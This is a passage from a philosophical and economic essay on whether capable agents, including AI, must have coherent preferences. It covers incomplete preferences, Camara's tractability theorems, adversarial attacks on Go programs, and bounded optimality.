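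An agent also needs protection only from the opponents it meets. The bookmaker could exploit Ana because he had computed a digit that she had not. If a superintelligent agent knows far more than anyone it deals with, nobody will exploit its remaining errors, and the pressure to correct them will be weak. Logical induction similarly requires safety only against tractable traders, and it guarantees coherence only in the limit.

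### An incomplete preference that nobody can exploit

In 2023 Thornley challenged the argument's first step by objecting to completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent, in which case a small improvement to one would make the agent prefer it. But the agent may instead have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where it would still prefer neither option after a small improvement. His example is a choice between careers as an accountant and as a clown.

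Suppose Carla would rather be an accountant on £41,000 than an accountant on £40,000, but has no preference between either of these jobs and being a clown on £30,000. No utility function represents her preferences, because it would have to assign the clown job the same utility as each accounting job, while assigning the better-paid accounting job a higher utility than the other.

Carla looks easy to exploit. She starts with the accountant's job at £41,000. A recruiter offers to exchange it for the clown's job, and she accepts because she has no preference against that. The recruiter then offers to exchange the clown's job for the accountant's job at £40,000, and she accepts again, which leaves her in her original job earning £1,000 a year less.

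She can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already given up or turned down. She may still exchange the £41,000 job for the clown's job. When the recruiter then offers the £40,000 job, she refuses it, because she gave up the same job at a higher salary. She remains a clown, which by her own preferences is no worse than where she started.

She can follow the rule without ever choosing something she likes less. Suppose that her current job is not worse than anything she has passed up, and that someone offers her another. If she does not prefer the new job, she can keep the one she has. If she does prefer it, she can take it without breaking the rule, because any earlier option better than the new job would, by transitivity, also have been better than her current one, and we supposed there was no such option. The same condition therefore holds after every offer,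 so she never ends up with a job worse than one she passed up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who did much to popularise the coherence argument, responded to Thornley by asking for "an example of something the agent actually does" that is incoherent but not dominated. Carla's behaviour is an example. If she is a clown and has never had a better offer, she may accept the £40,000 job. If she has given up the £41,000 job, she always refuses the £40,000 one. No fixed ranking of the three jobs by utility accounts for both patterns.

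Redescribing options can make almost any behaviour look coherent, as it did with Jack's circular preferences. A defender of the argument could say that Carla's preferences are coherent too, if "the £40,000 job after giving up £41,000" counts as a different option from "the £40,000 job". But we would then learn very little about capable agents from the claim that they will be coherent.

*Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* offers a less convincing example, in which a scientist searches for alien life without knowing whether the result will be an invasion, a peaceful meeting or nothing. The possible outcomes of the search rank very differently, but so do those of any lottery, and a coherent agent can value a lottery. The essay replies that the scientist has no basis for any probabilities, but that would be a problem with her beliefs and would not show that her preferences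 are incoherent.

### Whether capable agents would close their gaps

*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, is the best answer to Thornley. It argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by committing in advance to fill them. Wentworth had earlier argued that incomplete preferences need not leave an agent worse off, and here he retracts that claim.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and must agree before exchanging it for another. Each has a utility for every topping:

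| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Treated as a single agent, John and David prefer one topping to another only if both of them do. They prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings, because John would veto any change to anchovy and David would veto any change from it.

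Suppose David and John have an even chance of either having mushroom and being offered anchovy, or having anchovy and being offered pepperoni. Without a contract, they refuse both offers. David's expected utility is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and John's is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Now suppose they sign a contract in which John gives up his veto over the change from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his over the change from anchovy to pepperoni. They then accept whichever offer comes, which raises David's expected utility to 2.5 and John's to 2. Their chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same, but pepperoni replaces mushroom as the other possible outcome, and they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

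The contract needs adjusting if one offer is more likely than the other. Suppose the offer of pepperoni has a probability of three quarters. If David always gave up his veto, his expected utility would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. So they agree to draw lots, with David giving up his veto only one time in three. The chance of anchovy then stays at three quarters, the remaining quarter moves from mushroom to pepperoni, and both of them gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent can make this kind of bargain whenever it prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. If no such trio exists, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, and that capable agents will tend to complete them.

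Carla's three jobs have the structure that the argument requires. Her rule prevents her from ending up with something worse than an option she passed up, but it does not guarantee that she follows the best available plan. She might do better by committing, before any offers arrive, to accept some exchanges and refuse others, so that she is more likely to get £41,000 and less likely to get £40,000, with the same chance of being a clown. The fact that nobody can exploit Carla does not answer this objection, so defenders of incomplete preferences need another reply.

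Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their argument. In the basic version, the agent ignores the future when it trades but considers it when it signs the contract. A more far-sighted agent might accept a pizza it dislikes in order to exchange it later, so the argument would have to use each topping's value for later trades, which can change over time. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, they may find no contract that both want. The argument also requires an agent that can bind its future choices. Finally, Wentworth and Lorell leave how an agent would fill many gaps in its preferences as an unsolved bargaining problem.

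The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), also concludes that the need to avoid exploitation does not show that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility. He still thinks that the way the argument fails teaches us something about how to model such systems. The contract argument is compatible with his conclusion because it appeals to gains from commitment and does not require an exploiter.

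Even if Wentworth and Lorell are right that capable agents complete their preferences, doing so would not have helped the agent that bets on programs. Its preferences were complete and transitive from the start, since it always preferred being paid to not being paid. It made mistakes because it could not work out which bet would pay.

### Evidence from Go programs and language models

Research on the board game Go shows how large such mistakes can be in a program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained an adversary program specifically to beat KataGo, one of these superhuman programs. The adversary lets KataGo form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group, a strategy called the cyclic attack. It could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions before each move.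 One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it to win convincingly against a range of superhuman programs without help from a computer.

KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this made attacks harder but did not eliminate them. After the developer extended this training in February 2024, researchers trained a new adversary that won 56 per cent of its games when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. KataGo lost less often when it searched longer.

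These results count against the idea that a highly capable agent will have no errors left that matter. The adversaries had the unusual advantage of training against KataGo itself, but the expert who won by hand shows that a much weaker player can use what they found. KataGo lost because it misjudged which moves would help it win. A preference for winning over losing is coherent, unlike the preferences that a money pump exploits. Calling the losses mistakes also assumes that winning is the standard. If KataGo's standard were to play well against opponents like those it met in training, some of the same moves might not be mistakes.

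Evidence about language models bears more directly on the coherence argument. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports a study in which 23 models (18 open-source and five proprietary) repeatedly had to choose between two states of the world. Larger models were less often indifferent. Circular preferences became much rarer with scale, with a probability below 1 per cent in the largest models. Tossing a coin for each pairwise choice among three options would produce a circle a quarter of the time. A utility function fitted to the answers also predicted them more accurately for larger models.

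The low rate of circular preferences is unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that some kinds of coherence increase with capability. The evidence on completeness is weaker. A model that must choose one of two options cannot decline to rank them, so greater decisiveness does not show that its preferences are complete. To test for a gap in its preferences, researchers would have to find two options it wavers between, improve one slightly, and see whether it still wavers. *Utility Engineering* treats decisiveness only as a proxy for completeness.

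The researchers also asked the models to compare outcomes already described to them, so the models did not have to work out which action would bring about which outcome, as KataGo does with every move. A model could rank a long list of outcomes without its preferences forming a cycle and still choose badly when it had to act. The fitted utility function also summarises the model's answers, so it would include any mistaken ones.

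## When serving a preference well breaks the axioms of rationality

The economist Modibo Camara (2021) shows in *Computationally Tractable Choice* that, if some widely believed conjectures about computation are true, an agent with limited time can often serve its own objective far better by choosing in a way that no utility function represents. For many finite agents, which are bound to make some mistakes anyway, obeying the expected utility axioms would therefore be a bad policy, even though it would keep their choices consistent, prevent anyone from pumping money out of them, and let an observer fit a utility function to what they did.

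### Many decisions and little time

Camara considers agents that face many decisions at once, such as an investor with dozens of assets or a shopper in a supermarket. An outcome is a list of numbers (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) between 0 and 1, one for each decision. For the investor, xᵢ might be the income from asset i. A lottery assigns one of these lists to each possible case, so the incomes from two assets may rise together, or one may rise when the other falls.

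The agent picks from menus of such lotteries. On a product menu, it picks one option for each decision, in any combination. Product menus are short to write down but contain a huge number of combinations. With 98 decisions and two options for each, a list of 196 options describes 2⁹⁸ combinations, about 3 × 10²⁹.

A choice rule specifies what the agent picks from every menu it could face. Camara calls a rule rational if it maximises the expected value of a single continuous utility function on every menu. That amounts to obeying the four axioms, so "axiom-abiding" is a less loaded name. An observer infers this utility function from the agent's choices, so Camara distinguishes it from the agent's objective function, which might be profit or pleasure.

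He models the agent as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical device that can carry out any computer program. The machine reads a description of the menu and writes down its pick. The rule is tractable if the time this takes grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the description. This standard is lenient, since even a running time that grew with the hundredth power of the length would pass. It applies to the rule as a whole, not to any single menu, because a program could store the right answer for one menu or for a thousand.

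### What the axioms demand of a busy agent

One way to save time is to make each decision as if the others did not exist, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. Camara illustrates the drawback with an example about fruit. Someone can choose to receive an apple if a coin lands heads or an apple if it lands tails, and she faces the same choice about a pear, settled by the same toss. She can eat only one fruit before the other spoils, and she doesn't mind which. Her best plan is to take the apple on heads and the pear on tails, or the reverse, which guarantees her a fruit. If she brackets narrowly, every option looks like an even chance of a fruit, so she may well choose heads for both and have an even chance of getting nothing.

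Bracketing costs nothing if the agent's utility function is additively separable, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Theorem 1 concerns symmetric utility functions, for which it makes no difference which decision a payment comes from. It assumes P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick method for finding them. Under this assumption, maximising expected utility is intractable for every symmetric utility function that is not additively separable. An agent that obeys the axioms and has symmetric preferences and limited time must therefore choose as if it bracketed narrowly.

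This is a severe restriction. If an investor cares only about her total income, and her utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each asset, then an extra pound from one asset must be worth the same however much the other assets pay. So every pound is worth the same to her, and she must be indifferent to risk. If she is at all cautious and has limited time, she can't maximise her expected utility on every menu.

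The proof turns logic puzzles into menus. Suppose a host has to settle many yes-or-no questions about a party, such as whether to serve fish and whether to play music. Each guest has two wishes, about different questions, and is satisfied if the host grants at least one. Finding the plan that satisfies the most guests is called MAX 2-SAT. In the matching menu, each guest stands for one equally likely case. On each question, "yes" pays 1 in the cases of the guests who want a yes, and "no" pays 1 in the cases of those who want a no. If utility is the largest single payment, as in the fruit example, the expected utility of a plan is the share of guests it satisfies. An agent that maximised expected utility on every menu could therefore always solve MAX 2-SAT, which no tractable method can do if P ≠ NP. Camara finds a similar translation for every other symmetric utility function that is not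 additively separable.

Economists often answer worries about computation by saying that people need only choose as if they maximised expected utility, without actually calculating it. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, call this a false defence. If someone's choices match the solutions to an intractable problem, she has solved the problem, however she did it. For the same reason, it does not matter much whether people are Turing machines. If a person could always make the best choice from such menus, we could present the party to her as a menu, and her choice would give us the plan.

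Theorems 2 and 3 do not assume symmetry. Suppose someone is deciding where to live, how much sunscreen to buy and whether to buy a winter coat. Sunscreen and coats don't affect each other's value directly, but the value of both depends on where she lives. She can work out the best purchases for each city separately and then choose the city. Camara calls such methods dynamic choice bracketing. They remain fast as long as the decisions do not interact too much.

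To measure interaction, he draws a dot for each decision and a line between any two decisions that the utility function cannot value separately. The measure is the largest number of dots, all joined to one another, that can be left after deleting dots and merging dots that share a line. By Theorem 2, a rule that obeys the axioms is tractable only if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. Theorem 3 is a partial converse. When the number grows that slowly, dynamic choice bracketing finds the best combination on any product menu in polynomial time, given some preparation that depends only on the menu's size. A cautious investor's objective does not meet this condition, because the value of income from any asset depends on the income from all the others. Every pair of dots is therefore joined, and the measure equals the number of decisions.

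### The trilemma

An agent whose objective fails the test can obey the axioms and stay tractable only by maximising a simpler utility function instead of its objective. Alternatively, it can break the axioms and look for a tractable rule that does reasonably well by its objective. Camara measures how well a rule does by the share of the best possible expected payoff that it guarantees on every product menu.

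By Theorem 4, for many objectives, the share that any tractable rule obeying the axioms can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows. For the same objectives, some tractable rule that breaks the axioms guarantees at least half. The theorem covers symmetric objectives that increase with each payment, have diminishing returns, and grow slowly enough as payments accumulate, such as the square root of total income.

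The rule that guarantees half is greedy. It takes the decisions in order and, for each, picks the option that gives the highest expected payoff when combined with the choices already made, on the false assumption that all later decisions will yield nothing.

The greedy rule secures at least half of the best possible payoff. Suppose it picks option g where the best plan from that point on would have picked h. Replacing h with g lowers that plan's payoff by at most what h contributes to it. Because returns diminish, h contributes no more to the full plan than it would have added to the choices made so far, and the rule picked g because g added at least as much to those choices as h would have. So each step loses no more than it gains. The gains add up to the greedy rule's final payoff, so the total loss is at most that payoff, and the best possible payoff is at most twice as large.

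The greedy rule can do exactly this badly with the fruit. Suppose the apple is still available on either heads or tails, but the pear is available only on heads. The rule considers the apple first and has no reason to prefer tails. If it picks heads, the agent gets a fruit only half the time, whereas the apple on tails and the pear on heads would have guaranteed one.

The greedy rule breaks the continuity axiom because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. Let P be a guaranteed payment of 1 from the first decision, Q a guaranteed payment of 1 from the second, and R no payment. An agent with these priorities prefers P to Q and Q to R. Continuity then requires some gamble between P and R that the agent finds as good as Q. But the agent would rather have even a one-in-a-million chance of P than have Q, because Q pays nothing from the first decision.

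Camara points out that dropping continuity, the most technical of the axioms, would not be enough to save the idea of a rational agent. An agent can run any tractable rule that satisfies the axioms alongside the greedy rule, and keep whichever result has the higher expected payoff by its objective. The combined rule never does worse than the axiom-abiding one, and it also guarantees half of the best payoff. But it violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, so its choices do not fit even a simple ranking. When the objective is the largest single payment, a rule that partly randomises its choices can guarantee about 63 per cent of the best payoff.

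### Ninety-eight decisions

The proof of Theorem 4 includes a menu on which separable choosers do badly. Camara describes the menu for any number of decisions. The numbers that follow come from simple arithmetic for 98 decisions, with the square root of the total payment as the objective.

The possibilities are divided into 100 equally likely cases, and there are 98 decisions, each between two options, G and B. Option G yields 1 in a single case, which is different for each decision. It is case 1 for the first decision, case 2 for the second, and so on up to case 98. Option B yields 1 in cases 99 and 100 for every decision.

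An agent that likes payments and has a separable utility function considers each decision separately. It takes B all 98 times, because B pays 2 per cent of the time and G only 1 per cent. It receives 98 in 2 per cent of cases and nothing in the rest. By its objective, that is worth 0.02 × √98, or about 0.198.

The greedy rule also starts with B, which is worth 0.02, while G is worth 0.01. At the second decision, another B would raise the total in the two shared cases from 1 to 2, which adds only 0.02 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.008. G still adds 0.01, because its payoff comes in a case where the agent would otherwise get nothing, so the rule selects G. The comparison is the same at each of the remaining 96 decisions. The result is one B and 97 Gs, worth 0.02 + 97 × 0.01 = 0.99.

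With b choices of B, the payoff is 0.02 × √b + 0.01 × (98 − b), which is highest when b is 1. So the separable agent gets a fifth of the maximum payoff. On the corresponding menu with 9,998 decisions, it would get a fiftieth.

The best combination on this menu is easy to work out by hand. The axiom-abiding agent does badly because it has to maximise the same utility function on every menu. On some other menus the square root is too hard to maximise, so the agent has to use a simpler function everywhere. It could learn the right answer to this menu as a special case and still be fast, but then its choices would no longer fit one utility function.

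A tractable utility function can also include interactions between some decisions. Camara shows that these interactions must be sparse enough to leave a large group of decisions that do not interact with each other. He offers G and B on the decisions in this group and puts nothing at stake on the rest. If the function assigns lower utility to payments on most of the decisions in the group, he replaces B with an option that pays nothing, and the agent does even worse.

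### What an observer would conclude

Suppose an analyst watches the separable agent on many menus and fits a utility function to its choices. The fit is perfect. If the function values each payment equally, the analyst concludes that the agent wants the largest expected total and doesn't mind risk. But the agent cares about the square root of the total and minds risk a good deal. Arithmetic for the same 98 decisions shows how misleading the fitted function would be:

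| Choices | Expected square root of the total | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| B every time | 0.198 | 1.96 |
| G every time | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| B once, then G | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The separable agent scores about twice as high as the greedy one on the fitted function (last column), but about a fifth as high on the objective they share. An adviser who relied on the fitted function would tell the greedy agent to switch to B.

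The greedy agent poses a different problem, because no continuous utility function fits all its choices. On the menu with 98 decisions, its picks happen to maximise its objective, so an analyst who saw only those picks could guess the objective correctly. But on other menus, such as the one with the pear, its picks can fall short of its objective. If a preference is whatever utility function represents an agent's choices, the greedy agent has no preference, even though it serves its objective better than the agent that has one.

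Bossaerts and colleagues point out that an agent can satisfy Savage's axioms, which keep its choices consistent as evidence comes in, and still learn slowly. An animal that has to adapt quickly to survive should put speed first, even if some of its choices then look irrational.

Theorem 4 supports the premise that rationality alone does not determine what counts as an improvement, at least if rationality means obeying the axioms. An agent who switches from the greedy rule to a tractable rule that obeys the axioms becomes more consistent but can also become much worse off. However, the theorem takes the objective as given. Camara qualifies the mention of the agent's intrinsic objective with "if she has one", and the proof gives no reason to think that agents have objectives apart from their choices.

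### How far the result reaches

The theorems concern worst cases. A problem is intractable if no fast method solves every instance, but many instances may still be easy. Camara replies in *Tractable Choice* (2023) that objecting to this focus on worst cases amounts to objecting to the definition of rationality. A method might take a minute on 99 per cent of menus and a year on the rest. A sensible agent using it would stop after a minute and, if it had no answer yet, settle for something worse. That behaviour is tractable and reasonable, but it isn't rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time.

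The reply works for the claim that exact maximisation is intractable. It is less convincing for the guaranteed share of the payoff, because an agent that rarely faces menus like the one with 98 decisions may lose little by bracketing. How much it loses depends on how often the payoffs from its decisions rise and fall together. Investors' payoffs often do, since many assets lose value in the same crisis. Camara also cites experiments in which people bracketed so narrowly that they chose combinations of gambles plainly worse than others on offer.

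The results are also asymptotic. They describe how the difficulty grows with the number of decisions, but do not give the number at which a person or machine would have to start bracketing. A fast enough computer could maximise the expected square root on every menu below some size, and the trilemma would affect it only on larger menus.

Camara's results also all depend on unproved conjectures, unlike the proof that computable agents lose bets on programs. Theorem 1 needs only P ≠ NP, which 88 per cent of the theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll believed. Theorems 2 and 4 need stronger conjectures of the same kind, and Camara does not know whether weaker ones would be enough. The paper won awards at a 2022 conference on economics and computation, but in 2026 Camara still listed it as a working paper, under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*.

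Choosing well can be difficult even without many decisions. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) studies an agent with a fixed, finite set of actions that receives a signal about the state of the world. The agent knows the process that produced the signal, as an investor may know how a firm prepares its accounts, but must calculate how likely each signal is in each state. Unless one action is best in every state, always choosing the best action is intractable, even with only two possible signals. This result also relies on an unproved conjecture.

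Unlike Camara's agent, Liu's cannot use a rule of thumb to guarantee itself more. If P ≠ NP, no tractable deterministic rule can guarantee a larger share of the best payoff after every signal than the agent could guarantee by always taking the same action. So breaking the axioms does not always let a tractable agent guarantee more.

An earlier result about consumers seems to contradict Camara's. In *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010) prove that if any utility function fits a record of what someone bought at different prices and budgets, then so does one that is easy to maximise. So limits on computation have no observable consequences in their setting, but rule out most utility functions in Camara's.

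The two results are compatible because they concern different settings. Echenique and colleagues consider a finite record of purchases without risk, which many functions can fit, so the analyst can choose a convenient one. Camara considers choices between lotteries and requires one function to fit what the agent would do on every possible menu. The consumer result does little to help someone who wants to infer objectives from behaviour, because an analyst can always find a tractable function that fits a consistent consumer's purchases, even if her actual objective were intractable and she had relied on luck or help.

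### Counting the cost of computing

A defender of expected utility can reply that the greedy agent looks irrational only because we have left out the effort of thinking. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) develops this idea. Suppose someone without a computer is asked whether a large number is prime. She gains $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 if she passes. The answer follows from the number, so a logically omniscient agent would never pass, but most people would pass on all but simple cases. In Halpern and Pass's model, the agent chooses a program instead of an answer, and its utility depends on the payoff and on how much computing the program does. For someone who finds testing for primes laborious, a program that passes on hard numbers may have the highest expected utility.

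The model can also help explain some behaviour that otherwise looks like bias. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, new staff chose them more often than those who already had a plan switched to them. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, who observed this, suggested one possible explanation: a professor who is fairly happy with her plan may reasonably decide that comparing the others isn't worth the trouble. Halpern and Pass show how their model can express this explanation.

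Applied to the trilemma, the proposal would be that an agent can obey the axioms when choosing between programs, even though the program it picks breaks them when choosing between lotteries. This is coherent, and it describes a busy agent's aims better than the standard theory does. But choosing the best program may be harder than the original problem. Halpern and Pass assume that the agent already has probabilities for claims such as "this program will halt within 10,000 steps", and acknowledge that calculating these takes computation too. People also don't seem to decide in advance how much effort to spend on a hard problem, according to evidence in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026), which reviews two decades of research on such problems.

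Counting the cost of computation also gives the theorist more freedom because, as Halpern and Pass observe, it can make decisions appear consistent that otherwise would not. Without an independent measure of how costly an agent finds each computation, we could explain almost any choice by supposing that the alternatives were too much trouble to consider. Even with such a measure, the new utility function still includes the payoff, so we need to know how the agent values its payment. The greedy agent's 97 choices of G are a good result for little computation if it cares about the square root of its total payment, but an expensive mistake if it cares about the total itself. We cannot learn which it cares about by adding a cost for computing.

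## Why no standard of rationality replaces preference

The third premise of the argument for keeping the concept of preference implies that an agent without a preference cannot correct its mistakes by aiming at rationality, because rationality alone does not determine what counts as a correction. Camara's trilemma gave one reason to accept the premise, since an agent short of time can become worse off by obeying the axioms. Circular choices give a simpler reason, which applies however much time the agent has.

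### Three ways to mend a circle

Dina is looking for a flat and has found three. She has ranked them by rent, size and journey to work:

| | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | best | second | worst |
| Size | second | worst | best |
| Journey | worst | best | second |

Whenever she compares two flats, she picks the one that does better on two of the three counts. She picks A over B for its rent and size, B over C for its rent and journey, and C over A for its size and journey. No ranking of the flats fits all three choices, but if she reverses any one of them, a ranking fits the result:

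| Choice she reverses | Her new ranking | Count that gives the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | Journey |
| B over C | C, A, B | Size |
| C over A | A, B, C | Rent |

As with the stamp collector's preferences, all three repairs satisfy transitivity equally well. Economists can measure how much of an agent's behaviour would have to change to become consistent, but here each repair changes just one choice. If Dina cares most about rent, her mistake was picking C over A. If she cares most about size, that choice was right and her mistake was picking B over C. She could also reverse two choices, which would give one of the other three possible rankings, so coherence alone excludes none of the six.

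Some philosophers doubt that Dina has to change anything. Chrisoula Andreou argues in *Choosing Well* (2023) that circular preferences can be rational as long as the agent does not follow them to a plainly bad result. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, shows how a rule stated purely in terms of preferences could prevent such results. The rule comes from the theory of tournaments and excludes any option that another option "covers". X covers Y if the agent prefers X to Y and to everything that Y beats. Suppose Dina could end up with flat A but pay a small, pointless fee. Flat A without the fee covers flat A with it, because she prefers not to pay and both versions beat B and lose to C, so the rule excludes paying the fee. It still lets her take any of the three original flats, because none of them covers another. C beats A, for instance, but does not cover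 it, because A beats B and C does not.

Thoma also explains how one of Dina's choices could be a mistake by her own standard. People start from attitudes to features of their options, such as wanting a short journey, and can combine these attitudes badly when they form a preference between whole options. Dina counts wins but ignores how much each win matters to her. If she has a view about how much each matters, that view may determine which choice she should reverse, but she could not have worked out which one from the requirement to be consistent.

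### Two people who become rational and disagree

The same gap appears when nobody's preferences are circular. Suppose Ana and Ben are planning a week together. Ana likes the mountains best, then the coast, then home, and Ben's ranking is the reverse. Ana added up the train fares wrongly and thinks they can't afford the mountains. Ben thinks home would be unbearable because of the builders in his kitchen. He has their schedule, but hasn't worked out from it that they will finish before the week begins. So Ana and Ben both vote for the coast.

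If Ana and Ben became perfectly rational, she would correct her sum and he would draw the right conclusion from the schedule. She would then vote for the mountains and he would vote for home. They would agree about the fares, the builders and everything else that follows from what they both know, but they would disagree about where to go, and neither would be making a mistake. Meeting the same standard of rationality would remove their errors of reasoning but lead them to different votes, because they started with opposite preferences. For someone with no preference among the three options, the corrected sum would not make any vote better than another.

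### Reasons that hold whatever one wants

Many philosophers think that rationality requires more than coherence. On a substantive view, some things are worth doing and others are not, whatever anyone wants, and a perfectly rational agent does what there is most reason to do. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, mentions a version on which an agent's reasons determine both what is right and what is rational. If such a view is correct, then "become perfectly rational" does set a definite goal, and an adviser can tell people where they went wrong without asking what they prefer.

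Derek Parfit supported the substantive view by imagining a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. His preferences could satisfy every axiom, but Parfit thought them plainly irrational, and in *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever they want now. Thomas Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), also denies that reasons generally come from desires. Scanlon calls people irrational only when they fail to follow their own judgement, so a person who overlooks a reason may be mistaken without being irrational. The objection applies under either use of the word, because the agent's preference is not what makes the choice a mistake.

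The substantive view can also explain why Ana should go to the mountains and Ben should stay at home. Ana would enjoy the mountains and Ben would not, and Parfit accepts that such facts give people reasons. Ana and Ben therefore have different reasons, but their preferences don't create those reasons.

Humeans reply that reasons depend on what an agent cares about. David Hume held that reason can correct our beliefs and find means to our ends, but cannot show an end to be mistaken. Bernard Williams developed the point with Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Wingrave's family wants him to join the army, but he hates everything about military life. Suppose that nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. Williams could not see what his family would add by insisting that he still had a reason to enlist. Sharon Street extends the reply to Parfit's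 example, arguing that once we imagine a coherent but eccentric person in full detail, it is less obvious that he is making an error.

The two sides disagree about whether any fact gives a reason to every possible agent. Agony is the hardest case for the Humean, since few people can believe that its badness depends on a further preference against it. But even if Parfit is right about agony, his standard doesn't account for some mistakes. Suppose that on a Thursday, the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays accepts agony in 20 days instead of a mild pain tomorrow, because he thinks the agony will fall on a Tuesday. He has miscounted, and it will fall on a Wednesday. According to Parfit, he had most reason to take the mild pain in any case. But he has also made a mistake in arithmetic, which matters only because of what he prefers. We need his own ranking to explain why he will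 regret his choice when he discovers the right day.

Joseph Raz defends a middle position. He thinks that reasons rule out many options but typically leave several permissible, and that people choose among these according to what they want. Carla, who has no preference between being an accountant and being a clown, may have good reasons for both careers but no decisive reason to choose one over the other. If she then sets her heart on the circus but signs the accountancy firm's contract by accident, her reasons permit what she did, but she has still made a mistake. One could reply that setting her heart on the circus gave her a new reason to join it, but then her reasons depend on what she has come to prefer.

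The third premise is therefore false if rationality includes responding to reasons that hold for everyone and these reasons settle every choice. It is true on the Humean view, and on the middle position it is true wherever these reasons don't settle the choice. On all three views, an agent's mistakes by its own standard are a separate matter.

### The best program for a given machine

Perhaps the trouble so far is that the standards are too idealised. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), define a standard that finite agents can meet. Take a machine M and let L be the set of programs it can run. The machine will face one of several environments, and environment E has probability p(E). Running program l on M in E produces a history, meaning a sequence of states of the world, and a utility function U gives each history a number. The value of the program is its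 expected utility:

V(l) = Σ p(E) · U(the history that l produces on M in E)

A bounded-optimal agent runs the program in L with the highest value:

l* = argmax V(l), over all l in L

Perfect rationality is defined the same way, except that the maximum is taken over every possible way of responding to what the agent perceives, including ways that no program could carry out in time. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the right move but lose the game by running out of time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the highest expected score under tournament rules. A program with that score is bounded-optimal, even if nobody knows which program it is.

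The formula contains U, which Russell and Subramanian describe as "external to the agent". It defines the designer's problem, and the program need not contain any representation of it. In one of their examples, a machine has three procedures for choosing an action:

| Procedure | Running time | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| r₂ | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| r₃ | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

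If an action is worth nothing after four seconds, the best program runs r₁, because the other two procedures finish too late. If the deadline is eight seconds, the best program runs r₃, even though the machine and its procedures are the same. Russell and Subramanian treat the deadline as part of the utility function, because a deadline means that late actions are worth less. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, running r₃ alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running r₁ and then r₂ is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other program does better.

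Russell and Subramanian construct what they call a universal program, but it works only for utility functions that rank the actions in the same way and differ in how they treat time. A critic therefore cannot use it as a program that does well whatever the utility function. In this example, it runs r₁ twice and then r₃, on a machine four times as fast. It finishes r₁ after half a second and r₃ after 2.75 seconds, so at every moment it has an answer at least as good as any the slower machine could have reached.

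Changing the ranking brings the problem back. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, return to the bet on whether a number is prime, with $1,000 at stake and $1 for passing. Suppose that a machine can run either of two programs in the time allowed. The bold program always answers and is right 95 per cent of the time. The cautious program answers only when it has a proof, which it finds for 60 per cent of the numbers, and passes on the rest. For someone who wants the money, the programs are worth:

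- Bold: 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 900
- Cautious: 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 1 = 600.4

Now suppose that the owner of the machine needs primes for a cipher, and that a wrong answer is as bad for her as losing $20,000. The bold program is then worth 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 20,000 = −50, while the cautious one is still worth 600.4. Each program is best for one of the two owners, so we could not work out which to install from facts about the machine alone.

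Judging whether an agent is bounded-optimal still requires a utility function. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) observe in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that every policy is optimal under some objective. One such objective assigns 1 to the histories that the policy produces and 0 to all others. By that measure, even a program that loses every game of chess is optimal, so bounded optimality rules out no policy unless the utility function is specified.

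This shows only that bounded optimality needs a utility function from somewhere. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, it comes from a designer, who may care about sorting the post while the sorting machine cares about nothing. The psychologists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, adapt the idea to human beings, and they take the utility to express how good an outcome is from the decision-maker's own point of view. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, is resource-rational for a person in a given situation if no other heuristic that her brain can execute has a higher value of

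E[u(result)] − E[cost of using the heuristic]
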